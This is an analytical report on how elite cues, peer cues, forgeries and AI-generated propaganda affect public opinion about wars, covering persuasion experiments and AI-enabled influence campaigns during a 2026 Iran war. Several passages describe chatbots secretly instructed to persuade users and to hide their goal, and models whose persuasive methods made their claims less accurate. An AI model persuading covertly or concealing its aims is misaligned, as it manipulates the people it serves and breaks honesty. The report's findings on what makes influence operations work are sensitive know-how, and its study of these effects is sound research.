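In July 2014, while Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, the American Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas, but the public was divided. In a Pew poll that month, 60 per cent of Republicans blamed Hamas for the violence, while Democrats were split, with 29 per cent blaming Hamas and 26 per cent blaming Israel. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017) argue in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* that people draw on their own principles and look to each other, not only to politicians.

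They ran five experiments with about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. *Elite Cues or Social Cues*, a Weatherhead Center summary that Kertzer co-wrote, describes the method. Participants read an invented newspaper article, presented as real, about a policy debate in Washington, such as whether to send special forces to fight terrorism in the Middle East. The researchers varied two details independently. The article either reported that politicians from one or both parties supported the policy or gave no party's position. Participants were also told that other people taking the survey supposedly supported the policy broadly or opposed it broadly, or they were told nothing about those people's views. Some versions described these people as sharing the reader's political outlook.

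People became more supportive of a policy when they read that other participants supported it, and less supportive when they read that others opposed it. This held across the experiments, whereas the effects of politicians' positions varied by issue. Kertzer and Zeitzoff describe cues from peers as at least as strong as those from political elites. Trump voters and people with little trust in government paid less attention to what party leaders thought.

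Participants' existing views on whether military force works and how large a role the United States should play in the world predicted their answers better than cues from either politicians or peers did. An operation that changed what people thought their neighbours wanted would therefore still be working against attitudes it had not changed.

Peer influence may also depend on what people are judging. In the experiment that PsyPost reported, participants did not change their own limits on civilian casualties after learning what their political group thought. People may prefer to decide for themselves on a moral question such as how many deaths are acceptable, but find others' views more useful on a practical question such as whether to send special forces somewhere.

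### Why outsiders struggle to change a leader's position

If voters follow their party's leaders on a divisive war, an influence operation would have to change the leaders' position before it could change voters' minds. Saunders (2015), in *War and the Inner Circle*, gives reasons to expect this to be difficult. She studied how presidents keep legislators, senior officials and military commanders behind a war. A president bargains for agreement among them, rather than leaving it to chance or open debate, because they can block his other plans or alert the public to problems with the war. They are few enough for him to make concessions to each of them, and many have information that the public lacks.

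Saunders's main example is President Johnson's escalation in Vietnam. Johnson had won the 1964 election in a landslide, and the public knew little about Vietnam, so voters posed no immediate threat to his policy. Saunders argues that his main political task at home was managing other leaders. Johnson worried that a fight over Vietnam would endanger the Great Society, his programme of domestic reforms.

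In bargaining of this kind, a senator's position on the war depends on what the president and the senator's allies can offer or withhold. A network of fake accounts has no votes, appointments or budgets to trade. Leaders are also better informed than the public, and *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) suggests they may therefore rely less on outside endorsements. They may also be harder to influence with planted information.

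But Saunders did not study attempts by outsiders to persuade leaders, so her work makes the argument plausible without testing it. Politicians also attend to voters, as Tomz and colleagues found in experiments with Israeli parliamentarians. An operation that misled politicians about what voters wanted might therefore influence them without offering them anything. But they would have to believe the false impression over their own polling and the letters and meetings in their districts.

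The argument also covers only what leaders really think and say. Voters respond to what they believe a leader has said, and a forgery can change that belief without the leader's involvement.

### Forged endorsements

The experiments show that a stated endorsement can change opinion if people believe it. Republican experts lowered Republican support for bombing Iran by 14 points, and military opposition lowered support for using force by seven. If a fifth of Americans believed a forged clip of generals opposing a war, and it lowered their support by the same seven points, national support would fall by 1.4 points.

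That calculation ignores the fact that generals and senators can say the same day that a clip is fake. Journalists have good reason to ask them, because a senior officer or a member of the president's party who breaks ranks is news. The endorsements that would influence people most are therefore among those likely to be checked soonest. A false claim about a Security Council vote would be even easier to disprove, since the vote is public. On the day air strikes on Libya began in March 2011, 88 per cent of the 162 English-language newspapers that Mikulaschek examined reported that the council had authorised them, and 44 per cent mentioned that the vote was not unanimous.

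Claims about unnamed people are harder to disprove than claims about named ones. Guisinger and Saunders attributed the view on Iran to "many Republican national security experts", which was true but vague, and no one person could have denied it for all of them. But such a vague attribution may be less convincing on social media than in a survey, where people tend to accept what the researcher tells them.

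None of these experiments used forged audio or video, and none followed an endorsement with a denial. They measure how a forgery might affect people who believe it, but not how many would believe it or whether the effect would last after a correction. Forgeries could also make it easier for a politician who regrets criticising a war to dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

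### Faked consensus

The experimental evidence bears more directly on faked consensus than on forged endorsements, because Kertzer and Zeitzoff invented their peer cues. Some participants read that others broadly supported a policy and some read that others broadly opposed it, which could not both be true, but the cues still changed people's answers. Kertzer and Zeitzoff themselves warned of "disinformation from below" by state-sponsored "troll armies" with fake identities.

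A few fake comments can change the apparent majority in a small social media discussion. Suppose a news video has twelve genuine comments, half of them against a war. If fake accounts add eight more comments against it, apparent opposition rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Among thousands of comments, the same eight would make no visible difference. Generative AI reduces the cost of writing enough varied comments to matter in larger discussions, although platforms can remove the accounts and readers may suspect they are fake.

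Published polls are an imperfect check on faked consensus. The early polls on the Iran war differed enough to support quite different pictures of what the country thought. For narrower groups, such as veterans or members of one church, there may be no poll.

The main limitation of this evidence is that a survey differs from a comment thread. Kertzer and Zeitzoff told participants in one sentence what other respondents thought, and none of the five experiments used fake accounts, comments or likes. Participants also answered straight away. Some may have changed their stated opinion to fit in without changing what they believed, so the effect could disappear once they were among people who disagreed.

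### Stories that leaders repeat

An operation might also plant a false story that a politician then repeats as true. The story would gain a known speaker, news coverage and the trust of that politician's voters, which an anonymous account lacks. Experiments on party cues suggest that those voters would be the most likely to believe it.

But politicians usually repeat stories that suit the position they already hold. An opponent of a war might pass on a false report of a massacre, and a supporter might pass on a false report of a victory. Either story would give followers another reason for a view they probably already held, without changing the direction of the cue. If Howell and Kriner are right about backlash, a false story from the opposition could even strengthen support for the war among the president's voters. Planted stories that politicians spread seem more likely to widen a party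 divide than to move the whole public.

A planted story that leaders of both parties repeated early in an unfamiliar conflict could shift opinion more, because voters on both sides would hear it from people they trusted and few would know enough to question it. None of the experiments above tested how readily politicians accept planted stories, or how voters respond when a leader they trust has to retract one. Officials have repeated fabricated material in recent wars, but those cases can't show how often planting stories works, because they leave out the stories that politicians saw and ignored.

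## Experiments that measure how far AI persuades

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 experiment on whether a language model, a type of AI that generates text, could write propaganda as convincing as that of real covert campaigns. The researchers took six articles that journalists and other researchers had traced to such campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three new articles on the main point of each. They asked 8,221 American adults to read articles on two of the topics and say whether they agreed with a one-sentence summary of each article's claim. As a baseline, participants also judged the claims on the other four topics without reading anything.

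The propaganda included claims that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack to justify bombing a Syrian air base, and that Western sanctions had left Syria short of medical supplies. Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim. Excluding them raised agreement to 45.6 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for the original propaganda.

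These percentages measure belief in a claim, not support for a war. If an article persuaded 19 in 100 readers that drone strikes mostly target civilians, and each of them became ten percentage points less likely to support the strikes, support among readers would fall by about two points. National support would fall much less if few people saw the article. Believing the claim may also affect support less than this example assumes, as Berinsky's experiment with the Iraq death toll suggests.

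Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, ran a similar test with articles from DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site copied articles from other sites almost word for word until September 2023, when its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims well above the baseline, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible before and after the switch. This experiment also measured agreement with claims, not support for helping Ukraine.

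Short AI-written messages can also change views on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax, as Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared 24 models on ten American policy issues, including foreign policy, in a survey of 25,982 adults. Each further increase in a model's size added less to its persuasiveness.

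### Conversations with chatbots

Most experiments since then have used chatbots, which can respond to what a person writes. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. In the persuasion groups, the researchers instructed the model to persuade the person of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effects are points on that scale, so a ten-point rise does not mean that ten more people in every hundred changed sides.

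GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41 per cent) further in conversation than with a 200-word text, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52 per cent) further. Models trained with ten times as much computing were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. Further training aimed at persuasion raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as much as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. An influence operation would therefore not need a leading company's latest model, and the safeguards on such models would not stop an operation that ran its own model.

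Giving the models information about the person they were talking to, so that they could tailor their arguments, added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the British result.

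The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than tailoring did. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is especially concerning in wartime, when readers often cannot check a claim for days.

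Later research suggests that whether facts make AI more persuasive depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The topics were the American minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Telling the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT-5 much less persuasive, with no difference overall.

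Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign advertisement. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their percentage points represent people changing sides. On immigration, a video advertisement of up to a minute raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6 per cent of people, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier study. In a second round in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 11.8.

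Chatbots have had smaller effects on people's preferences between presidential candidates. In an experiment before the 2024 election, a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump, and that effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Many Americans judged the Iran war by their view of Trump, so the candidate experiment may be a better guide to opinion on such a war than experiments on tuition fees.

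### AI against expert persuaders

To test whether chatbots persuade simply because any attentive conversation does, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The tournament winners, canvassers and debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten issues and prepared for about eight hours each.

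The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about a non-political subject. It also shows how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuader | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

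The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching did not significantly improve their results. The AI stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when it had to write at a debater's length and pace. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

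Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI fit in more claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

The results for the slower AI probably better predict how persuasive covert accounts would be on social media. An account that poses as an ordinary person and answers every comment at once with 300 words would look suspicious. At a human pace, the AI lost its lead over expert debaters but roughly matched them, and few influence operations could hire people that good. The participants had also agreed to take part in the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few social media users would give a stranger that much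 time.

### How long the effects last

In one of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In the contest with expert humans, the follow-up came between five and ten months after the conversation. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

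The two results suggest that most of the effect disappears early and the rest fades slowly. If an effect shrank to 40 per cent of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but the longer study found 14 per cent left after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

Unless a vote in Congress or an election was coming soon, a wartime operation would therefore have to persuade the same people repeatedly. The effects might also fade faster in a war than they did in the experiment, because participants may have heard little more about their issue afterward.

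### From opinions to actions

An influence operation may aim to get people to protest, sign petitions or write to their representatives. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge some of them to sign one of eight real petitions, including one on nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

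In the conversations, supplying information was the most effective way to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who did.

An operation aimed at people who already oppose a war could therefore produce more letters and signatures without changing any poll answers. Politicians who judge public feeling by their mail might overestimate the opposition. However, signing a petition takes a minute, and the experiment does not show that AI could get people to join a march or refuse to serve.

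The researchers who compared AI with expert humans also tested whether a conversation could persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

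### What weakens AI persuasion

People resist a chatbot more when they think it favours the other party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct that view in three rounds of conversation, some participants read that it had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this message included a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

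Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 per cent. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so they were not simply ignoring the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting errors, so a warning could also weaken a chatbot that is telling the truth. In a war, a government could use the same kind of warning to discredit accurate information about civilian deaths.

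Telling people that an AI model was Chinese had no detectable effect on how far it changed their minds. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that they would debate a new model from either an American or a Chinese company. All of them actually debated GPT-4o, which argued against their position on either social media or whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security. Participants trusted the supposedly Chinese model less at first, particularly its good intentions, but both groups moved towards the model's position by about the same amount.

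The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It could exclude only differences above 0.28 standard deviations, and the average conversation moved opinion by 0.59. A loss of 28 per cent, as in the study of party bias, would be about 0.17 standard deviations, which this experiment could easily have missed. A Chinese label is also a milder cue than learning that a chatbot belongs to a country at war with one's own.

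Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues on which AI had been persuasive before (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They told everyone that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Opinion moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no further notice and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone knew they were talking to a machine, with or without the label.

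A third group saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. The effect in that group fell by about half, to 6.3 points. An influence operation will not publish its instructions, so a warning would have to come from a platform, journalist or government that had exposed it. The warning may also have to reach people before or during the conversation, because the experiment did not test whether learning the truth afterwards undoes the change.

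### Open and hidden persuasion

In all the chatbot experiments above, the researchers arranged the conversation and chose its subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, to build familiarity and trust.

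The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for the next eight weeks, from August to late September 2026. The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the person's existing view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

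The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. Changes are in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in a hypothetical vote, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
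| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation changed opinion about ten times as much. The hidden effect was barely distinguishable from zero for opinion and not distinguishable from zero for the vote. For the vote, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and every other answer as a no. The interval for the vote includes shifts of more than three points, which could decide a close referendum, but excludes anything near 21 points.

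The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end of the study. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

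But rarity does not explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received at least one hidden argument at 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. The hidden arguments were also short and appeared in the middle of conversations about something else.

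The experiment does not isolate the effect of concealment, because the open conversation differed from the hidden arguments in length and focus, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. The hidden arguments had a larger effect, 0.099 standard deviations, among people who had given an opening for the subject by discussing money or work in the 24 hours before the survey. That comparison is weaker evidence, because these people may differ from those who had not.

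People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Arguing more often or at greater length would probably have made the persuasion easier to notice. But participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

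### From basic income to war

Hardly any of this research concerns war. Goldstein et al. and Wack et al. measured belief in claims about wars. The chatbot studies dealt mostly with domestic policy, and none of them reports how AI affected people's support for a war their own country's soldiers were fighting in. None varied what the AI said about casualties or the chance of victory, two factors that experiments on public support for war have studied for two decades.

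The closest exception is *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), which tested whether a chatbot could bring Americans' views on helping Ukraine closer together. In December 2024, 811 people rated their view from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), then talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. With some of them, the chatbot argued for the middle position, keeping support at its current level. Polarisation, measured as the distance of people's views from the middle, fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group. A smaller effect was still detectable a month later among the 70 per cent who took part again.

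The control group may have exaggerated the difference, because Walter told the control group's chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. This may have hardened views that an ordinary conversation would not have changed. The chatbot also pushed supporters and opponents of aid in opposite directions, so the experiment does not show how far it could have raised or lowered average support. It does show that a short conversation could still change Americans' views on a war abroad nearly three years after the war began. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter found that a chatbot, a paid human and a written list of the same arguments all had about the same effect.

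Whether the gap between open and hidden persuasion would be as wide in a war depends partly on how much people already know. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because politicians have said little about it and few Americans have firm views. Conditions can be similar at the start of an unfamiliar war, but views harden once parties take sides. Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to have even smaller effects on polarised issues.

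The hidden chatbot's slowness is also a disadvantage. It took five weeks to raise its subject with a third of its users, whereas most Americans seem to have taken a position on the Iran war almost at once. By the time the chatbot's arguments had reached most people, those written for the war's first week might no longer fit the news.

A war could, however, give a chatbot more chances to persuade than basic income did, because people might ask it what is happening. In the field experiment, only 0.7 per cent of conversations were about the war in Iran. At that rate, a person who had ten conversations a week would discuss the war about once every fourteen weeks. But the experiment began months after the fighting started, and the share may have been much higher in the first days. Someone who asks about a war has chosen the subject, so the chatbot could answer at length without seeming to push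 it. The experiment did not test this, because its instructions allowed only a passing mention.

The operator in the field experiment also had unusual access, because it controlled an assistant that people used every day. A company could do the same with its own product, or a government could pressure a company to do so. A foreign influence operation usually has only its own accounts and websites. It might try to place material where chatbots search for answers, which Velez and colleagues mention as a possible source of larger effects but did not test. Otherwise it has to persuade strangers to start a conversation. If one American adult in a thousand, or about a quarter of a million people, had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, national opinion would shift by 0.02 points.

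Videos could reach far more people than conversations, as those of the fabricated funerals did, but they have not been tested against chatbots on this subject. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The researchers expected the video to arouse the strongest emotions and change policy preferences most. The video did no better than the long text alone and slightly worse than the long text with images. All three outperformed the short text on nearly every measure.

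Photographs had also been ineffective in the British newspaper experiment. The video result does not show how persuasive a fake video of a coffin or a captured soldier would be, because the researchers were testing video as a way to present a survey scenario. On social media, people who would scroll past a long article may watch a ten-second clip.

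## What AI influence operations in recent wars have done

Operators in recent wars have used AI mainly to make videos, articles, comments and fake authors, and seldom for the long conversations that were most persuasive in experiments. Fact-checkers can examine the posts but can rarely identify who made them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read what operators typed into their chatbots but see little of the audience. Firms that sell monitoring services have a commercial reason to find threats, so their reports need confirmation. None of these investigators has measured whether an operation changed anyone's opinion of a war.

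### Casualties

Many videos imitated the one of the crying toddler in March 2026, and PolitiFact found near-identical scenes in which only the family's ethnicity, clothes and words differed. A month later, *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) identified 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mostly posted AI-generated videos of American soldiers, many of them weeping or freezing. The videos had 29.6 million views in total. Some were labeled as AI-generated, but commenters still seemed to think the soldiers were real.

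At least some of these accounts were run to make money. Several of the soldiers asked viewers to follow them, and one promoted a shop while crying. A Facebook page called Brave Marine sent visitors to a site of maritime job adverts, and a phone number in that site's registration had previously been linked to fraud.

Cyabra says the 47 accounts it studied resemble known Iranian operations, partly because some had built an audience with harmless posts before switching to posts about the war. Neither PolitiFact article names Iran as the source, so an Iranian role is plausible but unconfirmed.

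Some posts gave a false death toll without using AI. The Journal's *Debunked* traced a video of flag-draped coffins to 2011, when it was described as showing four soldiers returning from Iraq. From 1 March 2026, people reposted it with the claim that 560 Americans had died in 48 hours. The actual toll on 2 March was four. Most of the AI-generated videos gave no number and showed one person's grief, so they were more likely to make people care more about each death than to change how many deaths they believed there had been.

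The videos also did harm unrelated to support for the war. Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord* describes fake footage of crying troops reaching relatives already anxious about how long the war would last. Shannon Razsadin, who runs a network for military families, told Tuquero that such videos also undermine trust in the official accounts families rely on, because the armed forces use the same platforms.

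### Expected success

Fake evidence of American defeats appeared as soon as the war began. *These videos don't show US strikes in Iran and counterattacks* (Weyand, 2026) identified AI-generated and outdated clips on X by 2 March. Later that month, *AI-Generated Videos Shared As US Military Setback Against Iran* (Das, 2026) examined an AI-generated video of an attack on an American naval vessel, which people had shared as real. Other posts claimed that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, but PolitiFact found no credible report that it had. Reporters can check whether a carrier is afloat, so a false report that one has sunk can lower hopes of victory only among people who haven't seen a correction.

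Iran also made videos that were obviously propaganda, not real footage. In one AI-assisted video, Iran attacked Lego-style figures of President Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over AI-generated rap. A commentary published in May 2026 by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called such videos more effective than American ones but included no measurement of their effect. The polls it cited showed that Americans opposed the war, but that opposition had formed almost at once, before most of the videos could have circulated.

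RSIS notes that the White House's montages of war footage and film clips showed only successful strikes, with no casualties or damage, but does not describe them as AI-generated. A government that holds the footage can make a war look successful by choosing what to release. Trump has used AI openly, posting an AI-generated video in February 2025 that showed Gaza rebuilt as a seaside resort with a golden statue of himself.

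The best-known forged statement by a wartime leader dates from March 2022, three weeks into the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks before that such a fake might appear, and the video was crude. Zelensky answered it the same day with a video of his own, and his soldiers kept fighting. A more convincing forgery, released when its subject could not reply, might do more damage.

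No one can come forward to deny words that forgers attribute to an unnamed soldier. Tuquero notes that fake weeping soldiers had already appeared in the war in Ukraine, and cites a November 2025 France 24 report that some of the "Ukrainian" soldiers had the faces of Russian streamers.

Two measurements suggest that praising the enemy's strength does not work well on Americans. In the spring of 2025, an Iranian operation posted messages on X, some from accounts posing as Latinos, claiming that Iran's military power had forced the United States to negotiate. OpenAI (2025) found that a typical post had between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. CSIS found that on Bluesky in 2026, posts presenting Iran's forces as successful or wronged did worse than other posts. These included invented victories and posts about American failure, but CSIS did not measure the spread of fake footage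 separately.

### Legitimacy and the liar's dividend

The United States struck a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Iranian authorities reported that the strike killed around 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister later shared a picture from the funerals showing lines of small new graves. According to Rigot, opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the picture AI-generated, but later verification showed that it was authentic.

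This is the clearest case of the liar's dividend in the war. The denial depended on two widespread beliefs, that AI can fake any photograph and that the Iranian government lies. Iran had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so its foreign minister had little credibility even when he was telling the truth. Reporters and analysts also need hours or days to verify a photograph that anyone can call fake in seconds. In the usual account of the liar's dividend, wrongdoers deny the evidence themselves, but here the denial came from people with no part in the strike and benefited the forces that had carried it out.

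Doubt of this kind can also endanger people. During the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing civilian deaths until they saw the consequences. They also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, and fake emergency alerts made with AI circulated alongside the official ones. In Gaza, Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old who was raising money for food, of being AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, but the blanket was real and the manufacturer had made the spelling errors.

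The operations that argued against the war mostly used real suffering. The school strike accounted for 6.8 per cent of the posts that CSIS could sort by topic in its study of Bluesky. False claims tended to exaggerate real events. After strikes near Gandhi Hospital in Tehran damaged the building and forced an evacuation, posts described this as a direct attack on a ward for newborn babies. A reader who checked would have found that the damage and evacuation were real, which makes the claim harder to refute than a wholly fictional massacre.

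No one has measured how many people the Minab denials convinced, or whether being convinced made them more supportive of the war. In Johns and Davies' experiments, the number of civilian deaths moved opinion more than pictures did, which suggests that a denial matters most when it makes people doubt the death toll. Someone who thinks one photograph is fake but accepts that the strike killed a hundred children has little reason to judge the war differently.

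### Divisions and costs at home

The CSIS study offers the best evidence on which subjects spread. The researchers collected 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 Bluesky accounts between 28 February and 31 March 2026 and used AI to sort them by theme. The last column of the table comes from a statistical model that compares posts on each theme with the other posts.

| Theme | Average reposts | Reposts compared with other posts |
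|---|---|---|
| Iran's forces as successful or wronged | 45 | about 35% fewer |
| Israel as the aggressor that drew America in | 54 | about 20% more |
| Divisions within the United States and its allies | 150 | about 41% more |

Posts that played on political divisions described the war as the work of corrupt leaders, or as a distraction from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. One false story claimed that President Trump's son Barron bought oil futures shortly before the fighting began. Other posts focused on fuel and food prices, or contrasted war spending with cuts to health care and food aid. Because fuel prices really had risen, these posts could focus on who was to blame without having to persuade people that the war was expensive.

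CSIS chose the 19 accounts because they behaved like accounts in earlier Iranian operations. It does not claim that Iran ran them, and some could belong to sincere opponents of the war. About 42 per cent of the posts were reposts from other users, so a popular post by a genuine American critic would count towards the success of its theme. In the study, criticism of American leaders spread further than praise of Iran, but the accounts may have been following public taste more than shaping it.

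Their audience was small and closed. CSIS estimates that 293,666 users saw the posts on divisions. Even if all were American adults, that would be about one in 900. The accounts circulated within 15 communities that had few ties to one another, and 11 of those relied heavily on a single account. Messages that reach only people who already agree can strengthen those people's feelings but do little to widen the opposition.

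An Israeli campaign during the war in Gaza targeted leaders more directly. Sato, a writer at The Verge, relays a *New York Times* report that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs set aside about $2 million for it. Hundreds of fake accounts posed as Americans and used posts written by ChatGPT to urge members of Congress to fund Israeli military operations. They focused on several Black Democrats, including Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House.

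The campaign seems to have been meant to mislead politicians about what their voters wanted, but there is no evidence that it changed any votes.

### Borrowed authority

Several operations invented experts instead of ordinary citizens. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Accounts run from Russia promoted it with posts written by ChatGPT. Its website published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia and marked down Western countries, and claimed well-known figures such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site credited one, on migration, to a food scientist.

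Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being the institute's partner. The institute "strongly rejects" the allegations, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). OpenAI said a handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

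An Iranian scheme, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named Bogus Bylines, relied on the credibility of real publications. It placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The first appeared in July 2025, and the pace increased after the war with Iran began.

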